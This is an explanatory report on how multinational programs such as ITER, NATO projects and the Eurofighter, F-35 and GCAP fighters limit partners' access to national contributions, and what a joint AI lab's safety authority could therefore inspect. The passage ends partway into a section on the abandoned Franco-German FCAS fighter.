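# Need-to-know limits on national contributions in multinational technology programs, and what a joint AI lab's safety authority could see

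## What it means to keep a nation's contribution closed to its partners

In a multinational technology program, several states pay for, design and build a product together, usually because it would cost too much for any one of them alone. Some fighter aircraft are built this way, as is ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the European atomic energy community, are building in southern France. Each member of a program supplies some of the parts, and sometimes lets its partners use a part without showing them how it works.

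A state joins a multinational technology program to gain from shared work. But it may also own technology that gives it an advantage over its enemies or its partners' industries, and it could lose more by giving that away than it gains by joining. So it delivers its part without sharing the design. Somebody still has to judge whether the whole finished product is safe, including that part. Suppose three countries build an aircraft and one of them supplies the flight-control computer as a sealed box. If the software has a serious fault, the aircraft may crash, regardless of who owns the source code. The engineer who must approve the first flight therefore has a reason to inspect the software, even though the supplying country has a reason to keep it secret.

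States that developed advanced AI in a joint laboratory could face the same conflict. The laboratory's safety body would want to inspect what each state contributed, and a state that disliked the inspection could contribute less.

### The basic terms

The flight-control computer is a national component, meaning any part, software, data, method or service that one member state contributes to a joint program. A magnet or a month of time on a state's supercomputer can also be a national component. The flight-control computer is also a closed component, which means partners may connect to it and use it but may not see its inner workings. Its supplier gives them a description of the interface (the plug, the voltages, the message format, the performance limits), and they design their own parts to fit it.

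An in-kind contribution is one that a member makes in goods, services or staff instead of money. Under the ITER Agreement, reproduced in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), members contribute components, equipment, materials, services and cash, and lend staff. The form of contribution matters because equipment, unlike cash, has technical details that a member can withhold. If a program buys a pump with common funds, it can require the seller to disclose the drawings. If a member donates the pump, that member deals with the manufacturer, and the program receives whatever the member has agreed to pass on.

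Workshare is the portion of a joint program's work that goes to each member's industry. A government that pays for a third of an aircraft may expect its factories to build about a third of it. Its engineers then learn a lot about that third and may learn little about the rest.

Under the need-to-know rule for government secrets, a person gets information only after someone has determined that an official task requires it, whatever the person's rank or clearance. The US Department of Defense's *NATO Security Briefing II* applies this rule to NATO secrets, requiring a reader to have the proper clearance, a special briefing, and a need to know. An admiral with the highest clearance but no task involving a certain radar has no claim to its file.

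Originator control is the right of the state or body that created information to set the rules for its use and further release. Under the UK Government's *Protecting international RESTRICTED classified information* (2020), which covers a low grade of secrecy, only the originator can decide whether a document's marking remains valid. A holder who thinks the marking is wrong must ask the originator. Because the originator is always a government or an international organization, a contractor may write an entire classified document without counting as its originator. The people who understand a component best may therefore have no authority to explain it to a partner's safety engineer.

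ITER's members use a separate vocabulary for the secrets of firms and research institutes. Background confidential information means know-how and trade secrets that a member developed before or outside the project and built into a part it supplies. If a firm perfected a welding method on submarine hulls and later used it on a reactor vessel, the method would be background even though the vessel belongs to the project. Takano (2016), in *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property*, contrasts background property with "generated" property, which comes from the project's own work, and notes that their access rules can differ greatly. ITER keeps a database in which members' agencies and contractors declare what they hold. A declaration can record that a secret exists without revealing it, which helps anyone who has to work out what they have not seen.

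The safety authority is the body that can approve, refuse or stop an activity on safety grounds. It may be part of the program or, like a national nuclear regulator, outside it. It judges a component from safety evidence, meaning the design data, test results, code analysis and records. It may also set hold points, which are stages of work that may not begin until it agrees. The first flight of the aircraft with the sealed box would be a natural hold point.

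### Four reasons for hiding a part

It matters why a state has closed a component, because different people have the power to open it again.

Military secrecy protects parts that become less useful once an enemy understands them. For example, a pilot who knows the distance at which a radar loses its target can use it to avoid detection. A state may trust an ally's intentions completely and still refuse to share that distance, because each additional office that holds it could leak it. Only the government that supplied the part can relax the restriction.

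Commercial secrets usually belong to firms, which fear losing money if the secrets get out. NATO distinguishes them from military secrets with an administrative marking, "Commercial", for proprietary information such as a company might submit in a bid. The marking can appear on a document that has no security classification. ITER's members defined confidential information as unpublished information that its owner has kept in confidence and that exists in documented form. The last condition excludes much of what manufacturers know. If a weld holds because one technician has learned by feel when to slow down, there is no document to hand over, and a safety reviewer would have to talk to the technician. Where documents exist, a firm may release them if the recipient promises confidentiality and could have to pay compensation for breaking that promise.

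Export law can keep a contribution closed even when its owner is willing to share it. Governments require licences to export certain technology, which can include drawings and technical explanations as well as hardware. An engineer who answers a partner's question without a licence may commit an offence, even if the two firms have signed confidentiality agreements. The decision to grant a licence rests with an official who may have no part in the program. ITER's members made sure that their agreement does not oblige any of them to transfer material, equipment or technology against their own export laws.

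A nation may also withhold knowledge because it fears that a partner will become a rival. This fear overlaps with commercial secrecy, but it concerns one particular recipient, and the knowledge need not legally be a trade secret. It may be ordinary engineering experience, such as which designs failed in testing and why. A partner who acquires enough of it can leave and build the next product alone. The members of ITER plainly had future competition in mind. In the European Commission's text, a member must license what it generates in the project to the others free of charge for publicly sponsored fusion research. It must also offer them a licence for commercial fusion, but it may charge for that licence, on terms no worse than it gives to outsiders.

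A state can give one of these reasons while acting on another. A government worried about a competitor can classify a document or refuse an export licence without mentioning competition, and its partners will find it hard to prove the real motive. This matters to a safety authority because the remedy depends on the true reason. A confidentiality agreement may satisfy a firm with a trade secret, but it has no effect on an export ban and does little to reassure a government that expects to be bidding against its partner in ten years.

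### Four audiences

To call a component closed is to leave something out, namely to whom. At least four audiences may want to look.

Partner states are the other governments in the program, with their ministries, armed forces and national laboratories. Partner firms are the companies that build the neighbouring parts. Giving a government access need not mean giving its firms access. Under ITER's rules, for example, each member receives a free licence to background property that is not confidential. It may pass the licence on to research institutes and universities on its own territory for public fusion research, but the rules do not list companies as recipients. For a supplier afraid of a rival, keeping partner firms from getting what their governments receive is probably the most important limit, because a ministry that learns how a part works cannot manufacture it without industry.

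The program's central staff have to make the parts work together, so they often need to see more of a contribution than a partner government or firm does. This makes their loyalty a concern. ITER's staff may not take instructions from any government, and members have promised not to try to influence them. But some are on loan from members, and appointments last at most five years at a time. Despite the rules, an engineer who has worked with another country's drawings may still remember them after returning to an employer who would like to know what was in them.

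The safety authority has a narrower interest than the other three. It needs to know how a part can fail and what happens when it does, but it doesn't need to know how to make one. For a pressure vessel, material certificates and test records may answer most of its questions while the manufacturing method stays with the firm. For software, the safety evidence can be much harder to separate from the secret. If reading the code is the only convincing way to rule out a fault, the authority needs to see the same code that the contributor wants to protect.

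### Closed to partners, open to the safety authority

A component can be closed to some audiences and open to others, and the ITER Agreement treats background confidential information this way. The supplier owes other members only its best efforts either to sell them a licence or to supply the same item for payment, and a partner who gets the item learns nothing more about what is inside it. The supplier's duty to the ITER Organization, the project's central body, is much stronger. The supplier must ensure that the organization has a free and irrevocable licence to use the information where it needs it to build, run or repair the facility, or where regulators require it for safety or quality control. The clause on other members does not include safety as a ground for access.

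Seven parties, several of them strategic competitors, signed a text that supports a claim to secrets for safety reasons but not simply for being a partner. This is good evidence that governments can accept that separation on paper, but weaker evidence that it holds in practice. The text also has at least two weaknesses.

One is the exemption for export law, which applies to the whole agreement, including the annex on intellectual property. On a plain reading, a member whose export law forbade a transfer could withhold even information that a regulator had asked for. Of the four reasons for hiding a part, export law is therefore the most likely to keep it from the safety authority as well as everyone else, unless the member's own government issues a licence.

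The other concerns who the safety authority is. ITER must obey the nuclear safety law of France, its host state, which takes part in the project through Euratom. To a supplier in Japan or the United States, the regulator is independent of the project but belongs to a country that takes part in it. If the supplier suspects that an inspector's notes will reach the inspector's own industry, showing a part to the authority may start to seem like showing it to a rival. The authority's decisions can also reveal protected information. If it forbids operation above a certain temperature, every partner learns something about the material, even if the authority releases none of the file.

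An authority does not always need the complete design, and some arrangements fall between full disclosure and none. Managed access is an inspection in which the inspected party may hide sensitive details but must still answer the inspector's question by some means. For instance, a host might cover a control panel and offer a measurement instead of showing it. A secure enclave is protected computing hardware that runs an agreed program on data that the other parties, and ideally the machine's operator, cannot read. An authority could use one to test a state's software and receive only the result.

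### Whether a joint AI lab exists yet

A joint AI lab is a laboratory in which several states develop advanced AI together. Unlike a reactor's, its national components would be computing time, training data, code, finished models, and researchers. By early December 2026, the idea had only recently moved beyond a proposal, and no such lab was operating yet.

European leaders launched the European Future AI Initiative on 2 December 2026, according to *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French president's office. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland initiated it with the European Commission. They want a non-profit research lab that practises open science and explores approaches beyond today's large language models. Private founders, including the chip designer AMD and the German technology company Schwarz Digits, have committed €800 million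 over five years, out of a first funding round of more than €1 billion.

The participating states also plan to give the lab 100 million hours of GPU time a year on public computers for five years. (A GPU is the kind of chip on which developers train most AI models.) That is roughly what 11,400 such chips deliver running day and night. It is an in-kind contribution in the strict sense, because the lab would use the machines while the states or their computing centres would presumably go on running them.

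Whether this counts as founding a lab depends on how strictly one defines the term, because at the launch the participants had not yet established the legal body, a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, which EU states use for joint digital projects. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start of operations. The initiative is also an imperfect test of the problem because it is committed to open science, and a lab that intends to publish its work gives its members less room to keep their contributions closed.

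An earlier agreement has a similar name but a different purpose. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that 29 countries had signed a treaty to set up that organization. Stan described it as an intergovernmental body for AI, which is different from a laboratory where states build AI systems together.

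## How NATO's secrecy rules decide who may see a nation's information

NATO's members have exchanged secrets under common written rules since the 1950s. The rules set out the steps by which an engineer in one country may gain access to another country's technical files.

The current policy, C-M(2002)49-REV1, dates from 2020 and followed a long review by the Security Committee, the NATO body responsible for these rules. According to a note at the start of the copy that Ukraine's security service posted in February 2026 (NATO, 2026), the committee added Enclosure H, on dealings with states and bodies outside the alliance, and revised the basic principles and minimum standards. Revision 1 still seems to be in force, since DKSI, Bulgaria's commission for information security, includes it among the NATO rules and lists no later version.

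The detailed rules are in binding directives. NATO's *Directive on Personnel Security* (2020) came out of the same review. For contractors, the Bulgarian list still has the fifth revision of NATO's *Directive on Classified Project and Industrial Security* (2015).

### One document's route

Suppose the country supplying the sealed flight-control computer writes a report on how the computer behaves when a sensor fails, and decides to give the report to a NATO project. Its government first picks one of four grades: Restricted, Confidential, Secret or COSMIC Top Secret ("COSMIC" is NATO's label for its top-secret papers). The government chooses Secret.

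NATO's *Security within the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* (C-M(55)15, 1972 edition with 1974 amendments), the alliance's older rulebook, makes a document with "NATO" on its cover the alliance's property, but the information in it remains the property of the originator. An originator can also use markings to limit who may see a document, even if it has no security classification. One sample marking in NATO's *Management of non-classified information* (2002) restricts a commercial document to the Eurofighter project.

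Now an engineer in a partner's defence ministry asks to read the report. If it is graded Confidential or above, the engineer needs a personal security clearance, which the engineer's own government grants after looking into their loyalty and character. The state that wrote the report therefore relies on another state's vetting. The engineer must also have had a security briefing and have a need to know.

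If all of that is in order, the report travels in two opaque covers, and nothing on the outer one shows that the contents are secret. A receipt inside, which the recipient signs, lists the document's reference number, date, copy number and language, but not its title. For top-secret papers, offices called registries record where each copy is. Anyone allowed to consult such records would at least learn that a report exists and who has it.

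Releasing information outside NATO is a separate step. The US Department of Defense tells its staff that the originator must approve the release and that the appropriate NATO committee obtains this approval. The older rules described the procedure for one kind of recipient, an international organization made up only of NATO members but separate from NATO. The committee had to agree unanimously. It could then release Confidential papers itself, but Secret and Top Secret papers also needed approval from the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's highest decision-making body. If the originator had no seat on the committee, the committee first had to ask for the originator's consent. If nobody could identify the originator, the committee took on the originator's responsibility.

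A joint AI lab founded by several NATO members would have been an organization of this kind. Each member could have given the lab its own information directly, but papers from other allies would have had to go through the committee.

### Who decides that a person needs to know

Under NATO's older rules, a responsible official in a person's own government department or NATO body authorized their access to classified information. The amendments in *Security within the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* (1980) did not change this. The employer, not the state that owned the information, therefore made the first decision about access.

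The person holding a document makes a second check. Under the older rules, the holder had to make sure that the next reader was authorized for the document's grade. The US Department of Defense gives its staff the same duty today, for conversations and electronic messages as well as paper, and tells anyone in doubt to ask a security officer or the registry. In practice, this lets every holder refuse to share. An investigator may trace a leak to the person who passed on a file but will rarely trace an accident to a file that nobody read, so a cautious holder probably has little to lose by refusing.

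NATO has also tried to encourage sharing. In its information management policy, NATO (2007) called for an emphasis on the "responsibility-to-share", balanced by need-to-know, and its 2020 security policy also pairs the two. The responsibility belongs to the people who manage information. It gives them a reason to circulate a report to everyone who could use it, but it does not entitle any particular engineer to a copy, and the call for balance does not settle which principle takes precedence when they conflict.

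Under the older rules, people outside government service also needed their own government to sponsor them. A university specialist whom a safety authority wanted to consult about the flight-control software could not have applied on their own, however relevant their expertise.

### From free circulation to originator control

The old and new rules differ most in what happens after the first delivery. Under C-M(55)15, a member that contributed classified information could veto its release outside NATO, but inside NATO the information could circulate "without reference to the originator", so long as each reader had a need to know. The recipient of a document could widen its distribution on the same condition. The partner ministry with the flight-control report could have passed it to a third ally's ministry, and the country that wrote it might never have known.

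Under the 2020 policy, originator control reaches inside the alliance, and the originator's rules bind the allies who receive its information.

This contrast is easy to overstate, because the old system was less open than its best-known sentence suggests. Originators were supposed to name the first recipients of anything graded Confidential or above. Anyone who wanted another copy of a top-secret paper normally had to get it from the nation or NATO body that issued it. A committee needed the consent of the governments that had contributed to a report before it could let governments take the report out of NATO channels and circulate it under their own national markings. Joint production projects had tighter rules. A project's board could release the project's information to an outside organization only after agreeing unanimously and then obtaining approval from the security authorities of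 all the participating nations.

The 2020 revision looks more like a general statement of existing practice than a new restriction, because much of the control it describes is older. By 2002, originators could limit a document to a single project. NATO's *Directive on the Security of Information* already gave them the final say over a document's classification in 2012, and by 2015 the alliance required consent before project information went to allies outside the project.

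The default did change between the 1970s and now. Allies could once pass a document on if its originator said nothing, but now they have to ask first, at least for project information.

It is harder to tell whether allies share less as a result, because the rules show what officials may do but not how often they refuse. The old freedom may itself have discouraged sharing, since a government that disliked losing track of its reports could keep them out of NATO altogether. Stronger control over later use might make it more willing to contribute. That is a plausible guess, but no count of documents supports it.

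### Projects and contractors

Enclosure G of the policy covers companies, which employ most of the people who build a shared weapon. The version in NATO's *Security within the North Atlantic Treaty Organisation* (2015) is nearly the same as the 2020 text. Allied projects, including some fighter programs, use rules like these.

A NATO project office awards the main contract. If the work involves information classified Confidential or above, the company needs a facility security clearance, which its national security authority grants after confirming that the site protects secrets properly. Employees who will read the material need their own clearances. A company that breaks the security rules can lose the contract.

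Every major project also has a program security instruction, which NATO calls a Project Security Instruction. This annex to the contract sets the project's security procedures and assigns responsibility for carrying them out. It includes a classification guide for grading each element of the project. The guide might, for instance, grade the computer's plug and message format Restricted and its failure behaviour Secret. The main contractor's suppliers follow the same guide. Smaller contracts may have a shorter document, a Security Aspect Letter.

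Enclosure G restricts a project's information to a narrower group than NATO's members. Giving information to an ally outside the project counts as a release, which requires the consent of the project office, the originator or both, depending on the case. Giving it to a contractor in a non-NATO country always requires the originator's consent and an existing security agreement with that country. The same limits would presumably apply to a safety expert from a non-participating ally, whatever the expert's clearance.

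The rules for bidders are less strict. A company without a facility clearance may still compete for a contract, and the contracting authority should keep the classification of the tender papers as low as it can while giving bidders enough information to make an informed offer. Someone therefore has to separate what bidders need to know from what the project would merely prefer to withhold. A safety authority could ask a project to do the same for it, though Enclosure G applies the idea only to tenders.

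A company may also lend a cleared employee to a firm in another country that works on the same project, arranging the loan through the national security authorities and the procedure for international visits. Those authorities must also approve visits to see material classified Confidential or higher, but two firms can arrange a visit at Restricted level between themselves. A safety reviewer who wanted to question the computer's designers in person would have to use the same channels.

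### Atomic information

NATO has separate access rules for nuclear secrets. ATOMAL is the marking for atomic information that the United States or Britain has released to NATO. To read it, a person needs an access briefing for that type of information, in addition to the clearance and need-to-know required for ordinary NATO secrets. An engineer with access to every Secret report on an aircraft would still need that briefing before reading an ATOMAL report on the bomb it carries.

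The handling rules are stricter as well. The US Department of Defense (2011) routed ATOMAL papers only through the country's central registry or a subregistry in the office of the defence secretary. Smaller offices, called control points, could receive the papers but could not copy them or send them on. Staff took regular inventories, and people with ATOMAL access had a new briefing every year. In the 1970s NATO wanted separate computers for this material. Where that was impractical, operators had to treat everything on the machine as equally sensitive until someone reviewed it, and block any terminal not authorized for that level.

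ATOMAL is probably the closest NATO parallel to a contribution that a state regards as exceptionally dangerous to share. Its owners shared it, but added a second access requirement within a system that was already closed. Exceeding the first requirement does not exempt a reader from the second.

### What the inspectors check

NATO sends inspectors to check these arrangements. The NATO Office of Security, the alliance's own security staff, inspected annually under the older rules and could examine a project's records of what it had released to outside organizations. National security authorities are responsible for the companies on their territory. They must have a way to learn of changes that could affect a company's clearance. Where they let contractors approve their own computer systems for Restricted material, they keep the right to inspect the security measures.

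These inspectors check whether secrets are well protected. Under the 1980 amendments, staff had to change a safe's combination at least every six months, and also whenever someone left or they suspected a compromise. Guards had to respond to an alarm quickly enough to stop an intruder from reaching the papers. If the flight-control report is in an approved safe and every receipt is in order, the facility passes. The inspectors learn nothing about whether the software will crash the aircraft, and they have no need to open the report.

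The two kinds of inspection were most alike for computers. In 1974 NATO set out how its own commands and agencies should buy computers for classified work. The supplier was to describe all the security safeguards and how they worked, provide hardware and software documentation on request, and explain how later modifications affected the security features. An independent team of technically qualified, security-cleared people was to test each computer before it handled classified information. New versions of the controlling software could not be used until someone had thoroughly checked their security features. Staff were to assume that no safeguard was reliable against a knowledgeable insider until someone had proved otherwise.

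Most of this would be familiar to a safety authority: the supplier hands over evidence, an outside team tests the product, and each new version is stopped at a hold point. NATO was evidently prepared to demand to inspect the inside of a supplier's product when a fault could expose NATO's own secrets. But the team tested whether the machine would leak secrets, and these buying rules covered equipment that NATO bought for itself. They gave nobody a right to open a component that a member state had contributed on condition that it stay closed.

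### When a safety engineer asks for the file

If the engineer who asks for the Secret report on sensor failures must approve the aircraft's first flight, that engineer has a good case under the ordinary meaning of need-to-know. Judging whether the aircraft is safe is an official task, and it is hard to do without knowing how the computer fails.

The supplying country can accept that an engineer's task is official but offer only a summary of test results, arguing that the full report is not essential. The engineer may reply that nobody can tell whether a summary is adequate without seeing what it leaves out. An engineer at a regulator outside the project is in an even weaker position, because showing the report to a non-participant may require consent even if everyone agrees that the task is official.

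Participants could settle the point in advance by naming the safety staff in the program security instruction, but Enclosure G does not require this, and it gives nobody the power to overrule an originator that refuses. Under the older rules, a government or the head of a NATO body could give access to someone without the proper clearance if it was absolutely necessary, but only during wartime or mounting international tension, so a peacetime test flight would not have qualified. The committee that could act in an originator's place did so only when it could not identify the originator.

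The older rules did make one party's refusal final in at least one other matter. If an employee with access to secrets at a NATO body wanted to make a private trip to a country on the list of special security risks, the head of that body could grant or refuse permission, but could not grant it once the employee's national security authority had recommended refusal. No comparable rule settles whether a safety task counts as a need to know, or who may insist on it against the owner of the information. An engineer who was refused could try to have the dispute raised in the North Atlantic Council, but the Council decides by consensus, so the country that refused could use its seat there to block a decision.

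## How fighter programs share work while partners keep technology back

In a shared fighter program, a partner's knowledge of a part depends on secrecy rules, which govern who may read about it, and on who designs and builds it. Governments divide that work by bargaining over money and jobs.

Europe's largest example is the Eurofighter Typhoon, which Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain develop and build together. According to the RAF's official history, *Eurofighter Typhoon*, British air staff learned in January 1983 that they were unlikely to get a new fighter unless several countries shared it. The partners hoped to save money and to strengthen their own aerospace industries. These aims conflict, because giving every part to the cheapest competent firm could have left some paying partners with little to build.

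### Dividing the aircraft

The four governments originally agreed to buy 620 aircraft. Hansard (1999), the official record of Britain's Parliament, lists 232 for Britain, 180 for Germany, 121 for Italy and 87 for Spain. Each country's share of production equals its share of the orders, so Britain's is 232/620, or 37.42%. *Management of the Typhoon Project* (2011), by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, gives the same British order and rounds the share to 37%. The earlier development work was split by different percentages. PwC's *Eurofighter industrial and economic assessment* (2024), a study based on the manufacturers' data, lists them with the main airframe parts.

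| Country | Aircraft ordered | Production share | Development share | Main airframe parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 232 | 37.42% | 33% | Front fuselage, part of rear fuselage |
| Germany | 180 | 29.03% | 33% | Centre fuselage |
| Italy | 121 | 19.52% | 21% | Left wing, part of rear fuselage |
| Spain | 87 | 14.03% | 13% | Right wing |

Britain's share rose between the two phases because all four countries cut their planned orders and Britain cut proportionately less, according to the National Audit Office's *Maximising the Benefits of Defence Equipment Co-operation* (2001). Matthews and Al-Saadi (2021), in *Organisational Complexity of the Eurofighter Typhoon Collaborative Supply Chain*, give slightly different production shares of 37.5, 30, 19.5 and 13%, and date them to 1985. Their German and Spanish percentages do not match the orders they list. The date also looks too early,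 since the Eurofighter consortium's own history, *The Programme*, says the countries had agreed on production shares by 1996.

The work shares then stopped matching each country's share of orders. By 2021 Britain accounted for 160 of the partners' 511 aircraft, or 31%, but kept 37% of the work. A British minister confirmed that the 37% share also applies to new aircraft for Germany and Italy, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK industry confirmed for 37% share of new Typhoon builds*.

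Officials call the principle of matching work to payment *juste retour*, or fair return. The NATO Eurofighter and Tornado Management Agency (NETMA), which manages the project for the four governments, adds up the value of the parts that cross borders. If one country has received too little, the agency makes up the difference in cash or extra work.

A percentage fixes how much work a country gets, but the partners negotiate which work, and they value design more highly than manufacturing. A partner can therefore receive all the work it paid for and still learn much less than another partner. Matthews and Al-Saadi count 42 responsibilities for designing whole systems, such as communications. BAE Systems of Britain leads 21 of them, Leonardo of Italy ten, Airbus in Germany seven and Airbus in Spain three, while all four share the lead on weapons. Britain leads half of the system designs but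 has 37% of the production work.

### Connecting to a part without knowing its design

The partners split each system into work packages, which are separate jobs with their own specifications and suppliers. For example, Airbus in Spain is responsible for the aircraft's communications system, and the German company Rohde & Schwarz leads the radio package. Rohde & Schwarz defines what the radio must do and passes the specification to suppliers in all four countries. A supplier builds and tests the equipment, then ships it to the company that installs it in the aircraft.

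The installer can treat the radio as a closed component and work from its interface specification. The specification has to cover the radio's connections, size, mounting points, heat output and required response time. If the radio stays within the agreed limits, its maker can redesign the inside without telling the installer.

Equipment arrives with a certificate of conformance, a statement that it meets its specification. The certificate helps only if the specification covers the right situations. If nobody specified what should happen when two computers restart at once, both could pass their tests and still fail together in flight.

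Work packages can also spread knowledge. Because of workshare, the electronics for the head-up display, which projects flight information in front of the pilot, were made from British drawings in three places abroad, then returned to Britain for final assembly and testing. The foreign manufacturers must have seen at least some of the design. But a drawing shows what to make and often leaves out why the designers chose it and which alternatives failed. The National Audit Office warned in 2001 that cooperation could lead British firms to share technical knowledge with potential competitors, and gave advanced fuses as an example.

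The Eurofighter partners intended to share all key technology equally. They set up five joint engineering teams, partly so that less information would stay within individual countries. According to Matthews and Al-Saadi, the teams made limited progress because the consortium gave them too little authority and each host country put its own interests first. Their evidence comes largely from interviews with industry executives, some of them anonymous. It supports a general complaint that countries kept information to themselves, but it includes no specific case of one partner refusing to show another how something worked.

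### The flight controls

The Eurofighter is aerodynamically unstable by design, so its computers have to correct its flight continually. Its flight control system is therefore a good test of how workshare affects safety-critical parts.

The National Audit Office's *Eurofighter 2000* (1995) reports that the British company GEC offered to develop the system alone. Its bid met the technical requirements and was far cheaper than the alternative, but workshare requirements ruled it out, and a consortium got the job. Brown's *Eurofighter crash-lands in audit* (1995) reports from the same audit that GEC Marconi believed a solo bid would have saved a third of the cost, though the company had an obvious interest in making that estimate.

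The consortium divided the software among the four countries. When GEC Marconi put the pieces together, they did not work properly, and it had to send them back. Matthews and Al-Saadi add that when a component failed Marconi's tests, the company had to return it to the foreign firm that had made it, wait for the repair, and start testing again. The only rig that could run a full trial of the computers was in Germany, at the aerospace company DASA, so Marconi could test the computers only as separate units.

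The delays arose because one company found the faults in testing and others had to fix them. None of this shows that a partner hid its code from Marconi. Even a safety authority with permission to see everything could have the same problem if it could not run the complete system or make the original supplier fix a fault quickly.

DASA provides a clearer example of a partner keeping technical work to itself. In late 1993, after problems with the existing flight controls, it began work on an alternative design and built a laboratory model before telling the other partners, according to FlightGlobal's *Eurofighter rejects new control proposal*. British Aerospace and GEC-Marconi later helped DASA assess the idea, but the consortium rejected it, apparently because such a radical change would have taken too long and cost too much at that late stage. DASA's reasons for secrecy are unclear. It may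 have feared giving away a promising idea, or wanted to check that the idea worked before criticizing a system its partners were building. Until DASA told them, the other partners were working on a safety-critical system without knowing that one of them was designing a replacement.

The watchdog recommended in its 1995 audit that future programs have one lead company, Barrie reported in *Flight International*. That would make it clearer who must fix a fault, but it would also give one country's industry a strong position, which partners with competing companies may refuse to accept.

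### How much the division of work costs

Matthews and Al-Saadi write that strict workshare raises a joint program's cost by 33 to 100% and accounts for costs up to 96% higher than those of an equivalent national aircraft. Both figures are second-hand, and the 96% should be treated with particular caution.

The National Audit Office's 2001 report compared estimates that officials made when they approved five joint programs. Officials expected the Eurofighter's development to cost the partners a combined 196% of what a national alternative would have cost. Nobody built the national aircraft, so the estimate can't be checked, and the auditors did not attribute the whole difference to workshare. Even if the figure was right, Britain would have saved money, because paying a third of the total would have cost it about 65% of the price of going alone.

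The five estimates closely fit a rule of thumb from the 1970s. The rule multiplies development cost by the square root of the number of partners, so a program with two partners should cost 141% as much as a national one, with three 173% and with four 200%. The estimates were 141% and 143% for the two-partner programs, 161% and 179% for the three-partner programs, and 196% for the four-partner Eurofighter. This could be a coincidence, or the estimators may have had the rule in mind. Matthews and Al-Saadi note that nobody has validated the rule empirically.

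Measured overruns don't isolate the cost of workshare either, though it clearly added to the bill, and they don't measure the cost of secrecy. In the auditors' 2001 survey, project managers blamed cooperation for £145 million of a £1.3 billion net overrun in development. (The published text calls this 2%, but it is about 11%.) A decade later the National Audit Office traced £2.2 billion of the Typhoon's £3.5 billion cost increase to a mixture of inefficient management, obligations to partners and difficult technology, which rigid workshare made harder to develop. It said it could not put a precise figure on each cause.

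### Why the radars differ, and who certifies the aircraft

The partners began with a common radar, and a consortium led by the British company Ferranti won the contract for it (Hansard, 1990). They have since moved to different versions of a newer type, which can steer its beam electronically without moving the antenna. Germany and Spain chose the Mark 1. Britain chose the Mark 2, which can also jam enemy radars, and in 2023 awarded BAE Systems an £870 million contract to develop and integrate it (Janes, 2023).

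The air forces used the aircraft differently, which probably made a single design less attractive. In 2008–09 the RAF flew its Typhoons for 10,000 hours, while each partner flew fewer than 4,000, and Britain needed ground-attack upgrades sooner. Joint upgrades required all the countries to agree. A British-only upgrade of early aircraft took four years from the first request to industry, while the auditors expected a joint upgrade of later aircraft to take seven. The joint upgrade was also a larger job, so the need for agreement did not explain all of the extra time.

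A national radar also preserves design skills at home. Leonardo's British business leads the consortia that supply the radar and defensive equipment for Britain and export customers, according to Oxford Economics (2025). A national radar may also let a country keep its jamming methods from its partners, though there is no good evidence that this was the deciding reason to build one.

Each of the four countries has its own military airworthiness authority certify the aircraft for its fleet, because Europe's civil aviation regulator does not normally cover military aircraft. Britain's is the Military Aviation Authority. NETMA checks that manufacturers fulfil their contracts, which is separate from checking that an aircraft is safe to fly. The national authorities can share evidence about common parts, but a different radar needs its own evidence because it may need more power or cooling and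 can affect other equipment. An authority that cannot get enough evidence may refuse to certify the aircraft.

### Know-how, source code and mission data

When a government complains that a partner is withholding technology, it can mean very different things.

Design know-how is the engineering experience that could help a partner become a rival.

Programmers write source code, which another program translates into instructions for the aircraft's computers. A country that has only the translated version can fly the aircraft but will find it very hard to examine or change the software.

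Mission data files help an aircraft recognize what its sensors detect, such as the signal of a particular air-defence radar. Air forces update the files as their enemies change equipment. The files can reveal what a country's intelligence services know, so a country may want to hide them from the country that built its aircraft.

Partners in the F-35, an American-led stealth fighter program, have no guaranteed share of the work, and their companies compete for contracts. Matthews and Al-Saadi argue that this puts smaller partners at a disadvantage against large American and British firms. Britain paid about a tenth of the cost of an early phase of development, which the National Audit Office thought was enough for only limited influence.

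In 2006 Britain's procurement minister, Paul Drayson, told US senators that Britain would not buy the F-35 unless it could operate and maintain the aircraft independently. The two governments reached an agreement later that year. But in 2009 Jon Schreiber, who ran the program's international affairs, said that no partner, including Britain, would receive the source code. The United States would update the software for everyone. A partner that wanted to add its own missile would therefore depend on the American program to change the code and schedule the work.

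Partners got more control over mission data. Britain and Australia prepare theirs in a shared laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and Norway and Italy set up another there. The aircraft's software reads mission data files in a fixed format, so partners can change the contents without seeing the code. Some partners, in turn, worried about what the aircraft's maintenance system was sending back to the United States, and the program paid for controls that would let them block some of it.

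For a safety authority, the missing source code is usually the most serious gap. An error in mission data could get a pilot killed in combat, for instance if the aircraft fails to identify a missile battery, but it is less likely than an error in the source code to make the aircraft uncontrollable. Without the code, a partner's authority has to rely on flight tests, records of how the developers checked the software, and American assurances. These may be enough to certify the aircraft, but it is hard to investigate an unexpected fault independently without the code.

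### Italy's complaint about Britain

Britain, Italy and Japan are developing another fighter in the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), and hope to have it ready by 2035. In April 2025 Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, complained publicly that Britain was not fully sharing its technology. He said Italy had removed its own barriers and Japan had nearly done so, but Britain was much more reluctant. The British defence ministry rejected the criticism and described the program as a good example of cooperation with its partners.

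This exchange shows that at least one partner was dissatisfied, but it is hard to judge who was right. Crosetto did not publicly identify a part whose design Britain had refused to show, and Britain did not say in its reply what it had shared. The complaint may have been about know-how that Italian industry wanted for future products, and withholding that would not necessarily affect whether anyone could certify the aircraft.

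By June 2026, funding was the more visible problem. Carrer (2026), in *L'aereo franco-tedesco non decollerà*, reported that Britain had guaranteed only temporary funding and that the delay was irritating Japan. A partner that doubts the program will last has more reason to protect its designs, since it may later have to compete with the countries that saw them.

### Why the Franco-German fighter ended

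That worry also arose in the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a French, German and Spanish plan for a fighter that would operate with drones and a shared communications network. In early June 2026, news broke that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had decided to drop the fighter. Singsit (2026) gives the program's estimated value as $115 billion in *Germany, France abandon $115bn new-generation fighter jet programme*.

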